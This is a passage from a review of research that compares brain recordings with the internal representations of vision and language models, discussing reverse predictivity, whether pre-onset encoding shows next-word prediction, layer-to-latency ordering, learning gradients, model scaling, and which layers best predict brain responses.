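The researchers found some evidence that models converge as they become more capable, rather than as they get larger. They rated each EEG model by how well its activations predicted 16 standard properties of EEG, such as the strength of different brain rhythms. Within a family, higher-rated models matched models from other families better on both measures. Higher-rated models also matched language models better with CKA, but not consistently with nearest neighbours. These correlations are tentative because the study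 used only 14 models, six viewers and one television series.

### Predicting the model from the brain

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, March 2026) used neurons recorded in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys to predict the units of vision models. The stimuli were 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other unusual versions, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026).

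In the usual direction, good models explained about half the variance in the monkeys' neural responses. In the reverse direction, the neurons failed to predict many of the models' units. When the researchers predicted one monkey's neurons from the other's, they found no such asymmetry. They concluded that the models represent features of images that the monkey brain does not.

The comparison between monkeys is an important control because it shows that noisy recordings don't automatically produce an asymmetry. It doesn't rule out every effect of limited sampling, because recordings sample only some of the neurons in each monkey, whereas a researcher can read every unit in a model. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier presentation of the project, reported recordings from 288 sites in two animals. This is a tiny sample of IT, so unrecorded neurons might predict some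 of the model units that the recorded neurons didn't predict.

Some evidence also suggests that the difference between predictable and unpredictable units matters for behaviour. In the earlier presentation, the 10% of units that corresponded best with the neurons were better than the worst 10% at predicting how well humans and macaques told objects apart. This held across object categories.

Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that reverse prediction, from brain to model, can expose a mismatch that barely affects RSA and CKA scores. Suppose a brain region carries one signal, and a model contains that signal with a variance of 10 and 100 unrelated signals with a variance of 0.1 each. Half the model's variance then has no counterpart in the region. CKA is still 10/√(10² + 100 × 0.1²), or 0.995, because it squares the variances and so gives small signals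 very little weight. Regression from model to brain would predict the region perfectly, but regression from brain to model could predict only one of the model's 101 signals. Mineault suggests that networks and brains can share a few strong dimensions in this way, while networks have many weak ones of their own.

A model can have high reverse predictivity and still explain little of what IT does. For example, a model that could only tell animals from vehicles would probably be easy to predict from IT.

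Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks*, showed how the two directions can trade off. They changed a vision model's training so that more of its variance fell along a few dimensions. Reverse explained variance rose from 12% to 29% on another set of macaque recordings. To combine the forward score F and the reverse score R, they used

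2FR / (F + R)

which is low if either score is low. It rose from about 20% to 31%. The researchers describe the loss in forward prediction as modest, but these rounded averages imply that F fell to about a third from at least 44%. The model became easier to predict from the brain partly at the expense of predicting the brain.

All of these reverse-prediction results come from monkeys and vision models, so they may not apply to people or to language. *Cross-Species RSA Reveals Conserved Early Visual Alignment but Divergent Higher-Area Rankings* (2026) compared networks with different learning rules against human fMRI and macaque recordings. The results were consistent across species in early visual areas but differed in higher ones, partly because the stimuli and the capacity of the models differed.

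### Patterns across brain regions

Höfling and colleagues first scored each model against 19 visual regions in the usual way. They resampled their ten viewers to estimate the uncertainty in the top score for each region, and treated any model within that range as tied with the best. In most regions several models tied, although they differed in architecture, training data and purpose.

They also compared each model's score with the similarity between two people's brains. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) had proposed that a model should be as similar to a brain as brains are to each other. With regression, the best models reached or exceeded that level in almost every region, so regression could no longer distinguish between them. With RSA, they still fell short. The top model overall, a version of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, scored 0.22 in V1, or 57% of the similarity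 between two people.

To separate the tied models, the researchers tested whether each one reproduced a region's pattern of similarity to other regions. They scored the similarity between V1 in one person and each of the 19 visual regions in another person. They then scored the model layer that best matched V1 against the same 19 regions and correlated the two sets of scores. A simplified example uses four regions, ordered from early to late in the visual pathway.

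| Compared with | V1 | V2 | V4 | FFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Both models score 0.30 on V1. Model A's scores fall along the pathway as the brain's do, and correlate almost perfectly with them. Model B matches every region about equally well, and its scores correlate with the brain's at −0.37. A model that closely resembles V1 shouldn't match later regions just as well, because those regions respond to more complex features.

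The patterns were very consistent across people and differed between regions. For six of the 19 regions, they also resembled the strengths of the physical connections between regions, which the researchers took from scans of 1,065 other people. No model reproduced the patterns as well as another human brain did. The V-JEPA 2 models, despite their high scores, reproduced most regions' patterns poorly. Requiring a model to do well on both tests greatly reduced the number of candidates for most regions. L-PACT includes a similar requirement for a model's pattern of relationships with recording sites.

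This test may unfairly favour another person's brain over a model. fMRI blurs signals between neighbouring regions, which could make V1 and V2 look more alike in everyone, and nothing in a vision model would be expected to reproduce that blur. The models' shortfall may therefore overstate how far they are from the brain. The blur less easily explains why models with equal scores have such different patterns, since it is the same for all of them.

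Höfling and colleagues use these results to distinguish a predictive tool from a computational model. A tool only has to predict responses accurately. An earlier abstract of *Only Brains Align with Brains* gives the example of a "digital twin", a simulated brain region that researchers can experiment on. A computational model is supposed to process input in a similar way to the brain region, so it should also reproduce how that region relates to others. By this standard, V-JEPA 2's high scores are weak evidence that it processes short videos in the same way as the visual cortex, although it may be one of the best tools for predicting the cortex's responses to them.

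## What the timing of the match shows about prediction and order of processing

A model can closely match a brain region without processing its input in the same order as the brain. Researchers can test whether the order is the same using recordings with millisecond timing, which show when a model's activations best predict the brain signal. Two widely discussed claims about language depend on this evidence. One is that the brain predicts the next word before hearing it, much as a language model does. The other is that a language model's deeper layers match later stages of the brain's response to a word.

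### Predicting brain activity before a word begins

GPT-2 learned language by predicting the next token. If listeners also predict upcoming words, their brain activity might contain information about a word before they hear it. Researchers look for this with pre-onset encoding, which uses a word's vector to predict brain activity from before the word began.

The most influential evidence comes from *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, which Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published in 2022. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute podcast while 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers represented each word by its GloVe vector and fitted a separate regression to predict brain activity from the vectors at each time lag before or after the word began. The vectors significantly predicted activity at 160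 electrodes in the left hemisphere. Averaged over these electrodes, the predictions were most accurate 150 to 200 ms after a word began, but they were already better than chance 800 ms before it began.

GPT-2 vectors predicted brain activity better than chance as early as 4 seconds before the word. This is less informative than the GloVe result because GPT-2 vectors also reflect the preceding words, so they should predict the brain's response to those words.

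When GPT-2 failed to predict a word, the vector of its wrong guess predicted brain activity before the word well, and the vector of the word actually spoken predicted the activity after it. Overall activity was higher before a word when GPT-2's prediction was more confident, and higher about 400 ms after a word to which GPT-2 had given a low probability.

In a separate experiment, 50 people read the transcript through a ten-word window and guessed each next word. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The words they predicted well were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.79. People can evidently predict many words when asked to, but this doesn't establish that they do so while simply listening. Goldstein's group relied on the brain recordings for evidence of that.

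### How the order of words can produce the same result

Neighbouring words are related. "Sherlock" often comes before "Holmes", and an article often comes before a noun. If the current word is "Holmes", the previous word was probably "Sherlock", so a regression can use the vector for "Holmes" to help predict the brain's response to "Sherlock". That response begins before "Holmes" does, so the vector for "Holmes" can help to predict brain activity from before the word begins, even if the listener predicted nothing.

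Suppose that each word's vector is a single number and that the brain responds only to the word it is hearing. Then

r(next word, activity) = r(next word, current word) × r(current word, activity)

If the vectors of neighbouring words correlate at 0.5, and brain activity correlates with the current word's vector at 0.2, the next word's vector will correlate with the activity at 0.1.

In *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such relations could explain the 2022 result. They first replicated it with MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. Word vectors predicted the activity before a word in all three. The predictions were also 17% to 46% better, depending on the listener, before words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. Researchers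 had taken both effects as signs of prediction in the brain.

Schönmann and colleagues then repeated the analysis on what they call passive control systems, which contain information about the stimulus but can't predict anything, and found both effects again. In one test, they replaced the brain recording with the vectors of the words being spoken, so they used each word's vector to predict the vectors of earlier words. In the other, they replaced it with the sound of the speech, measured as its loudness and its energy in eight frequency bands.

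| What the word's vector had to predict | Better than chance before the word? | Better before predictable words? |
|---|---|---|
| MEG, natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| MEG, computer-generated speech | Yes | Not reliably |
| Static vectors of earlier words | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of natural speech | Yes | Yes |
| Sound of computer-generated speech | Yes | No |

The 27 listeners in the second MEG data set heard computer-generated speech. Predictable words had no reliable advantage in either their brain recordings or the sound of the speech. So in both data sets, the brain results followed the pattern in the sound. Another possible reason for the missing advantage in the brain recordings is the smaller amount of data, since each of the 27 listeners contributed less than a tenth as many words as each of the three in the first data set.

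### Why two corrections fail

Goldstein's group anticipated that related neighbouring words might cause a problem. In one control, they gave each word a vector of random numbers, so that words with related meanings no longer had similar vectors. They also removed repeated word pairs, so that the regression couldn't learn that "Sherlock" precedes "Holmes". The vectors still predicted brain activity before the word began.

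When Schönmann and colleagues applied this correction, random vectors still predicted the sound before the word too. The regression must therefore have learned something more general than repeated pairs. For example, if "dog" follows "the" in one sentence and "a" in another, no pair repeats, but a short, quiet word comes before "dog" both times. The regression can learn to predict a quiet moment before "dog" without any information about what the word means.

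The other correction, residualisation, subtracts from each word's vector the part that a linear regression can predict from the previous word's vector. Goldstein's group had used a simpler version. After residualisation, word vectors no longer predicted the vectors of earlier words, as intended. But they still predicted the sound of earlier words, and in natural speech they still did so better for predictable words.

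For example, suppose there are three equally common words, A, B and C, each with a vector of one number.

| Previous word | Its vector | Its loudness | Vector of the word that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is uncorrelated with the previous word's vector, so residualisation has nothing to remove, but the column still predicts the previous word's loudness perfectly. The same could be true of a brain response. Correcting the vectors can't remove relations that exist in the language itself, because the brain's responses to the language also contain them.

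Schönmann and colleagues found the same problems when they analysed the words and sound of the podcast from the 2022 study, so the problems aren't specific to the Sherlock Holmes stories.

The same problem also applies to GPT-2's wrong guesses. GPT-2 computes each guess from the preceding words, so the guessed word is related to them whether or not the guess is right. The guessed word's vector could therefore predict the brain's response to those preceding words, even in a listener who predicts nothing. GPT-2's confidence also depends only on the preceding words, so the same explanation could account for a link between its confidence and brain activity.

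### What would count as evidence of prediction

Schönmann and colleagues propose that pre-onset encoding should count as evidence only if the brain score exceeds the score for a passive control, such as the sound. Their MEG scores did not exceed the sound's score. However, the raw scores are hard to compare because an MEG recording is much noisier than an audio file, so its score could be lower even if the brain predicted every word. The researchers acknowledge this noise and suggest that ECoG recordings might pass the test.

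A brain score above the sound's score wouldn't prove that the brain predicts the next word either. The higher score could come from the brain's responses to the meanings of earlier words. These meanings are related to the next word, and eight frequency bands capture them poorly. A better baseline might be a simulated brain recording with realistic noise that contains responses to the words already heard but no predictions.

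One reviewer asked whether any sign of prediction remains after accounting for relations between words. In their published response, Schönmann and colleagues argued that this kind of analysis can't answer the question, and recommended using less natural speech, where researchers can control these relations more tightly.

Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, tested instead whether the activity before a word resembles the response to it. They used the same Sherlock Holmes MEG data and the podcast ECoG data. If the brain activates its representation of a word early, a regression fitted to activity after the word begins should also work on activity before it. On pre-word activity, a regression fitted about 300 ms after onset worked only in a narrow window just before the word. Even this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the earlier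 activity that correlated with the later activity. The removal left ordinary pre-onset encoding, which fits a new regression at each lag, largely intact.

In the reviews published with *Reassessing prediction in the brain*, a reviewer objected that the brain might store a prediction in a different form from its response to the word it then hears. The researchers agreed that their test rules out only early use of the same neural pattern, but they pointed to another test that doesn't require the two patterns to match. When they added the next word's vector to the current word's vector, the brain score didn't rise until about 250 ms after the current word began, slightly later than the next word's average start at 230 to 240 ms. Adding the previous word's vector raised the score from the start of the current word.

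This is stronger evidence against early activation, although it would miss a prediction that no weighted sum of the vector could capture. It also conflicts with two earlier results. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King found that adding future words improved predictions of fMRI responses. Azizpour and colleagues suggest that fMRI may reflect broader context instead of single words, partly because that study averaged all the words in each 1.5-second TR. Goldstein's group found that adding the upcoming word's random vector to the previous word's improved predictions of activity before onset. But the upcoming word could have helped by providing information about words before the previous one, which that comparison didn't include.

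In *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on Schönmann's paper, Antonello (2026) describes the alternative explanation as a "mirage", in which the structure of language creates the appearance of prediction. Antonello points out that encoding results are correlations and calls for experiments that test causes. Antonello and Alexander Huth had earlier proposed another explanation for why predictive models fit brain data, so Antonello isn't a neutral observer.

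Goldstein's group came closest to a reply in November 2025, several months before the final version of Schönmann's paper. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, they accept that a match before word onset may reflect either prediction or leftover information about earlier words, and that correlations over time can't easily separate the two. This is more cautious than their 2022 conclusion that the brain is "constantly predicting the next word".

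The brain may well still predict words. Schönmann and colleagues stress that they don't dispute this, and cite many studies in which brain responses and reading times depend on how predictable a word was. Those effects come after the word, so they could also arise without prediction if unexpected words are harder to fit into the sentence. Pre-onset encoding seemed to avoid this ambiguity, but in natural speech it has another that is equally serious.

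### Deeper layers and later activity

The same 2025 paper reports the main ECoG evidence that the order of the layers matches the order of the brain's response. Goldstein's group reused the podcast recordings to fit regressions for all 48 layers of GPT-2 XL. For each layer, they found the lag at which the regression scored highest in a brain region, then correlated these lags with the layer numbers.

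| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and lag |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near early auditory cortex | 28 | No clear order |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

The spread was widest in the temporal pole, where the match with the first layer peaked about 100 ms before the word began and the match with the last layer peaked about 400 ms after it began. The main analysis used the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, but the same order appeared for words it failed to predict and when the analysis used the layers of Llama 2. An April 2026 correction (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*) replaced some wrongly drawn plots without changing the results.

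Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent observations. The p-values for these correlations, some below 10⁻²⁰, are therefore too small. A further analysis is more convincing because it allowed the relationship to differ between electrodes and between patients and still found a significant effect of layer.

Raugel and colleagues extended the finding to many more models in their 2025 MEG study, using the recordings of the three Sherlock Holmes listeners. They reversed the usual regression and predicted each layer's activations from the MEG signal at each moment. Their "temporal score" is the correlation between the depth of nine layers and the times at which their matches peaked. Averaged over nine models, it was 0.99. GPT-2 XL scored lowest of the nine, at 0.85. Two of the models, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, aren't transformers, so the order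 doesn't depend on that architecture. Untrained versions of the models didn't show it.

A temporal score of 0.99 means only that the layers peak in a very regular order. If nine layers peaked one after another at 400, 401, 402 ms and so on, the score would be 1, although the whole sequence would take 8 ms. The average is also smoother than the results for single models.

Larger models and longer contexts produced a clearer order.

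| What the researchers varied | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model (the Pythia family) | 0.44 with 14 million parameters | 0.96 with 12 billion |
| Context given to Llama-3.2 3B | 0.19 with one word | 0.93 with 1,000 words |

With only nine layers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so there was no reliable order for the smallest model or the shortest context. Extra context helped considerably less beyond 50 words, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did little better than one with 3 billion.

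### What else could produce the order

Raugel and colleagues conclude that language models and brains share a "computational path". But the order could also arise because a language model's layers progress from mostly representing the word just received, in the first layer, to predicting the next word, in the last. A listener hears those two words one after the other, so early layers would match the brain's response to the first word and late layers its response to the second, even if the brain and the model processed each word in completely different ways.

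Goldstein's group tested a version of this idea by creating 10,000 sets of artificial layers that blended GPT-2 XL's first and last layers in gradually changing proportions. The real layers showed a significantly stronger order, so a steady shift from one word to the next can't fully explain the result. But the shift may be uneven in real layers, which this control doesn't cover. The peak 100 ms before word onset in the temporal pole also suggests that neighbouring words affect the timing, since activity before a word can't be a response to hearing it.

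Several of Raugel's results fit this explanation. Untrained models can't predict the next word, and models with little context or few parameters predict it poorly. The bidirectional models BERT and RoBERTa don't learn by predicting what comes next, and their layers showed no significant order either. However, a model's language performance tracked its temporal score when the researchers varied context but not when they varied model size. If next-word prediction were the whole explanation, the two should probably have risen together in both cases.

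Raugel and colleagues also compared the quarter of words that were easiest to predict with the quarter that were hardest. The temporal score was 0.92 for the easiest words and 0.83 for the hardest, and the peak times didn't differ reliably, so they ruled out predictability as the sole cause. But to test whether late layers match the response to the following word, they would need to sort words by how predictable the following word was, rather than the word itself.

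Schönmann's passive controls could also help here. If deeper layers also matched later parts of the sound, the order would come at least partly from the speech itself. Researchers could also insert longer pauses between words. If late layers represent the next word, their peaks should shift later when that word does.

Goldstein's group also compared the language models with a traditional sequence of linguistic features: speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. These features predicted the recordings less well, and their peaks showed no significant order. The lack of a significant order is weak evidence against the traditional sequence, because four levels can be arranged in only 24 orders. Even a perfect order has a one-sided p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, and a single swap of neighbouring levels would make the result non-significant.

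Even if the order does match, GPT-2 XL passes each word through 48 separate layers, whereas the recordings show a sequence over time within a single brain region. Goldstein's group suggests that a recurrent network, which reuses the same units from moment to moment, may be a better model of such a region.

### Forward activations and learning signals in vision

The visual areas of the brain form a rough sequence that starts at V1, so vision researchers have tested order across brain areas as well as over time. They have also extended the comparison from how a network processes an image to how it learns.

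Most neural networks learn by backpropagation. The network first processes an input from its first layer to its last, and a loss function measures the error in its output. It then works backwards to find how a small change in each layer would alter the loss. The result for each layer is called a gradient, and training uses the gradients to adjust the network's weights. With gₖ as the gradient for layer k,

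gₖ = Jₖᵀgₖ₊₁

where Jₖ describes how the activations of layer k + 1 change when those of layer k change. Each gradient depends on the one above it, so the network has to compute the deepest gradient first.

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, a Meta study published in May 2026, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues looked for both stages in the brain. They used fMRI from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs, and MEG from four people who saw 22,500. They ran the images through DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and predicted the brain responses first from its activations and then from its gradients. If the brain uses something like backpropagation, the gradients should match brain activity that occurs later than the activity matched by the activations, and gradients from deep layers should match earlier activity than those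 from shallow layers.

| | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a region's distance from V1 and its best-matching layer | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Order of the peaks in MEG | Shallow layers first, deep layers last | All layers together, at the same time as the last layer's activations |

The activations followed the expected order in both space and time, although the correlation of 0.35 between distance from V1 and best-matching layer means that distance accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The gradients did not follow this order, since early visual areas matched deep gradients best and areas further from V1 matched shallower ones.

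The gradients of all eight vision models tested nevertheless predicted brain activity. Adding them to the activations also improved the predictions, even with the total number of columns kept at 300. The improvement was greatest in later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the image appeared. As DINOv3 trained, the improvement grew until step 10,000 and then shrank.

Raugel and colleagues suggest that this extra match may reflect learning in the brain. But gradients also contain information about the image. Computing them involves the activations of many layers, so they may add visual information that a single layer's activations lack. A brain region could respond to that information without computing gradients.

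This also weakens the evidence against backpropagation. All the gradients for an image come from the same loss, so they may share information, such as how unusual the image is for the network. If the regression relies mainly on this shared information, the match to brain activity will peak at the same time for every layer's gradients, however the brain learns. The gradients also depend on the choice of loss, and nobody knows what loss, if any, the brain minimises.

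Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and deep networks "likely rely on fundamentally different mechanisms" to learn. Their results count against a much narrower hypothesis, that the brain computes DINOv3's gradients in DINOv3's order. The participants were looking at photographs, not learning a task that would produce clear errors, so there may have been little learning to detect. fMRI and MEG would miss fleeting signals at individual connections between neurons in any case. The researchers suggest recording directly from neurons, or from animals as they learn a controlled task.

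## Which models and layers predict brain responses best, and why

Researchers have ranked many models and layers by brain score to find the best predictor and learn what makes a good one. They have looked most closely at model size, the amount and kind of training, and layer depth.

### Model size

In 2023, Antonello and colleagues found that a language model's score on fMRI recordings of stories rises with the logarithm of its size:

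score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of parameters)

As models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, a 240-fold increase, their scores for predicting brain responses rose by only about 15%. Each tenfold increase in size added about the same amount, roughly 6% of the smallest model's score.

Hong and colleagues found the same relationship with ECoG in *Scale matters*, using a 30-minute podcast and models from 82 million to 70 billion parameters. The lag at which the models predicted best did not change with model size. Scores stopped rising above about 13 billion parameters. The researchers called this a plateau, though one of the journal's reviewers at first read it as a decline.

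Larger models usually have wider layers, which give the regression more predictors. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study by Lin, Zhu and Schuler that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width to measure how much training added. On this measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. By contrast, Hong and colleagues reduced the dimensionality of the activations with PCA and report that larger models still scored higher.

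AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, used the 128 units from each model that best distinguished sentences from a control condition, such as lists of nonsense words. Neuroscientists use the same contrast to locate language regions in the brain. Across eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, size did not predict the score, and the average score fell from 1 billion parameters upwards. The ranking stayed largely the same with 1,024 or 4,096 units.

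Differences between the recordings may explain part of the disagreement. Antonello's group had many hours of stories from each participant, enough to estimate weights for the extra information in a large model. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over five data sets, and the average probably depends mostly on short texts. Another model they tested, SmolLM2, reached 63% to 105% of the noise ceiling at the end of its training on the three sets with sentences or short passages, but only 13% and 5% on the two with stories.

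Scaling has limits in vision too. Gokce and Schrimpf evaluated more than 600 vision models in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024). As the models grew, their object recognition kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match with neural recordings levelled off.

### Training and next-word accuracy

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested each Pythia model at 34 points during its training on about 300 billion tokens. For about the first 128 million tokens, the score stayed close to that of the untrained model. It then rose sharply and peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training. After that, it stayed roughly level or declined.

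The models' knowledge of grammar improved in a similar pattern to the brain score, while their world knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the brain score had levelled off. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the brain's language network mainly represents the formal structure of language. But anything else a model learns early, such as the meanings of common words, would produce a similar curve. The brain score also began to rise before the grammar scores did. The researchers suggest that grammar tests may miss gradual progress because they mark each answer right or wrong.

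Brain scores rose with next-word accuracy only until about 2 billion training tokens. After that, the models kept getting better at predicting words but not brain responses. The review by López-Cardona and colleagues describes a similar result from Hosseini and colleagues, in which a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored almost as high as models trained on billions.

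Both results rely partly or entirely on the 2021 data sets, in which sentence position, word rate and static embeddings account for most of what GPT-2 XL explains. Once a model has learned the few things these recordings can reveal, its score cannot improve, even if the model becomes more like the brain in other respects. This limit remains even without leakage, which AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided by holding out whole topics or stories.

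Evidence on later stages of training is mixed. One study in the review found that training models to follow instructions raised their scores by 6% on average across 25 models, while another found no significant benefit once it controlled for model size.

### The language of the training data

Most of this research used English. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used fMRI recordings from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. Two of the models it tested, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B, have the same architecture and size, but about 90% of LLaMA's training text was English and about 55% of Baichuan's was Chinese. The table shows scores as a fraction of the noise ceiling.

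| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| BLOOM-7B | Several | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| XLM-R | Several | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

A different institution recorded each language, so differences between the columns could come from the scanners or the participants. Those factors cannot explain the reversal between LLaMA and Baichuan, because both models predicted the same recordings. A low score can therefore mean that a model learned too little of the listener's language, rather than that its architecture is unlike the brain.

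Guo and colleagues also argue that grammatical distance between languages lowers the score independently of training data. They acknowledge that three languages provide very little evidence for this, and Baichuan's scores don't fit the claim. French differs from Chinese on 44% of the grammatical features they compared and English differs on 48%, yet Baichuan predicted French listeners' brain responses less accurately than English listeners'. Baichuan was probably trained on far more English than French.

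### Why middle layers often score highest

In most of the language studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, a layer somewhere in the middle of the model predicted brain responses best. In the study by Antonello's group, the OPT models peaked about three-quarters of the way through, while the LLaMA models peaked fairly early and then declined slowly. Predictions from the encoder of Whisper, a speech model, kept improving up to its last layer.

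The usual explanation is that a language model processes text in two phases. Its early layers combine tokens into increasingly abstract representations of what the text means. Its later layers turn these into a prediction of the next token and discard information that doesn't help with the prediction. The middle layers would then contain the most information useful for other purposes, including predicting brain responses.

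Some evidence from outside neuroscience supports this. Skean and colleagues found that middle layers beat final ones on 32 standard language tasks, by up to 16%. Antonello and Cheng found that the layers with the best brain scores also had the highest intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary.

Hong and colleagues use the two phases to explain why the best layer comes relatively earlier in larger models. They suggest that building the meaning takes about the same number of layers in any model. If it takes 20 layers, for example, the best layer would be halfway through a 40-layer model but a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one.

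Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, question whether some layers predict brain responses much better than others. They analysed the same *Little Prince* recordings as Guo and colleagues, using mBERT, a 12-layer model trained on many languages. They divided the brain into 416 regions and compared every pair of layers. Most pairs did not differ significantly in most regions, even though layers further apart had less similar activations. GPT-2 gave a similar result. A larger model, Mistral, showed clearer differences between layers, but only in some regions.

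Neither surprisal nor intrinsic dimensionality changed across layers in the same way as the brain scores. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that neither prediction nor compression of information is the main reason for the match between models and brains. This evidence is weak because when brain scores barely change from layer to layer, there is little variation to compare with any other measure.

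Their method may also have hidden differences between layers. Each word's context was only its own sentence, about 15 words on average, so the deeper layers had little context to use. They also convolved the word vectors with a standard blood response, so every layer's features partly reflected word rate, and the regression they describe did not include word rate as a separate predictor. The best-predicted region was the primary auditory cortex, where a text model is more likely to succeed by tracking the pace of speech than its meaning.

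Guo and colleagues did find a middle-layer peak in these recordings, even with mBERT, whose best layer for English was the seventh. They analysed single voxels in language regions, so the peak may be too small or too local to show up in averages over large regions.

In XLM-R, which has 24 layers, the peak came at layer 15 for English and French but at layer 18 for Chinese. XLM-R's tokeniser splits a Chinese word into 2.4 tokens on average, compared with 1.4 for an English word. Accounting for this difference removed about 60% of the delay for Chinese. This fits the two-phase explanation, because a model that receives words in more pieces must combine more of them before it can represent what the words mean.

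### Shared prediction or widely useful features

Schrimpf's and Goldstein's groups took the success of models like GPT-2 at predicting brain responses as a sign that brains and language models share the goal of predicting the next word. Antonello and Huth proposed another explanation in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024). To predict words well, a model has to learn features of grammar, meaning, topics and people. These features are useful for almost any language task, so the brain needs them too, whether or not it predicts words.

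If shared next-word prediction produces the match, the layers that best predict the next word should also best predict brain responses. Antonello and Huth found that these layers predicted brain responses worse than others in the same model. The plateau that AlKhamissi and colleagues observed also favours feature discovery, since a model that has already learned the widely useful features can keep improving its next-word predictions by learning details that have little to do with brain responses.

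XLM-R, a model with 560 million parameters, was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. It scored 0.83 for English listeners, almost as high as LLaMA-2-7B at 0.85. A model can therefore score well without being trained to predict the next word, although filling in gaps is still a form of prediction.

None of this rules out prediction in the brain. A listener might anticipate the general meaning of what comes next rather than the exact word, in which case the final layers of a language model would be the wrong place to look for evidence of prediction. The feature discovery explanation is also hard to refute, because nearly any model that scores well will have learned something useful. It is easier to test if researchers can identify which features produce the score.

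### Finding the part of a layer that matters

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how much of a layer the regression needs. They used reduced-rank regression, which works as follows:

1. Fit a ridge regression from all the layer's activations to all the recording sites.
2. Find the few patterns across sites that account for most of the predicted activity.
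3. Work out which weighted sums of the activations produce those patterns. Each weighted sum is one direction in the layer.
4. Keep the k most important directions, fit a new regression using only those, and score it on held-out data.
5. Repeat with larger values of k until the score stops improving.

In two datasets recorded with electrodes in or on the brain and one fMRI dataset, 1% to 3% of the dimensions predicted brain responses as well as all of them did. In a GPT-2 XL layer with 1,600 activations, that would be 16 to 48 directions. Directions learned from other participants also worked well for a new participant, so they aren't specific to one person.

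The directions that best predict the brain differ from those that vary most in the model. Paris and Finn generally needed hundreds of PCA components to predict as well as reduced-rank regression did with tens. This is a problem for comparisons that apply PCA first. Guo and colleagues, for example, kept only 100 components, so a model could score lower just because its brain-related information lay in the components they dropped.

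Paris and Finn point out that the recordings may be too coarse to reveal more than a small number of directions, so brains and models may share more features than these results show. They also found low-dimensional matches with an untrained GPT-2, so such matches don't depend on the model having learned language.

The directions also contain some of the nuisance features listed earlier. In all three data sets, a word's position in its sentence was easier to decode from these directions than from the same number of PCA components. In some cases, so was the loudness of the speech, although the models had received only a transcript. Loudness must have varied with something in the text, which the regression kept because it helped predict the brain's response to sound.

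### Features that people can interpret

A direction in a layer has no obvious meaning, so Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used a sparse autoencoder in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. This is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature in the study responded to descriptions of places, and another to informal talk about emotions.

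The study used fMRI recordings from eight people who heard each of 200 sentences three times. The researchers combined each sentence's average surprisal with about 32,000 sparse features from one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For each voxel, a lasso regression selected a small set of features, and a ridge regression then estimated their weights. In the voxels used to validate the method, an average of 18 features predicted the response about as well as the layer's original 2,304 activations.

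In the middle frontal gyrus, surprisal alone predicted responses about as well as surprisal and the features together, but adding the features significantly improved predictions in the temporal language regions. The same pattern appeared in two other data sets. Frontal regions therefore seem to respond largely to how difficult a sentence is. This is compatible with the brain predicting words, but like other effects of surprisal, it could also arise without prediction.

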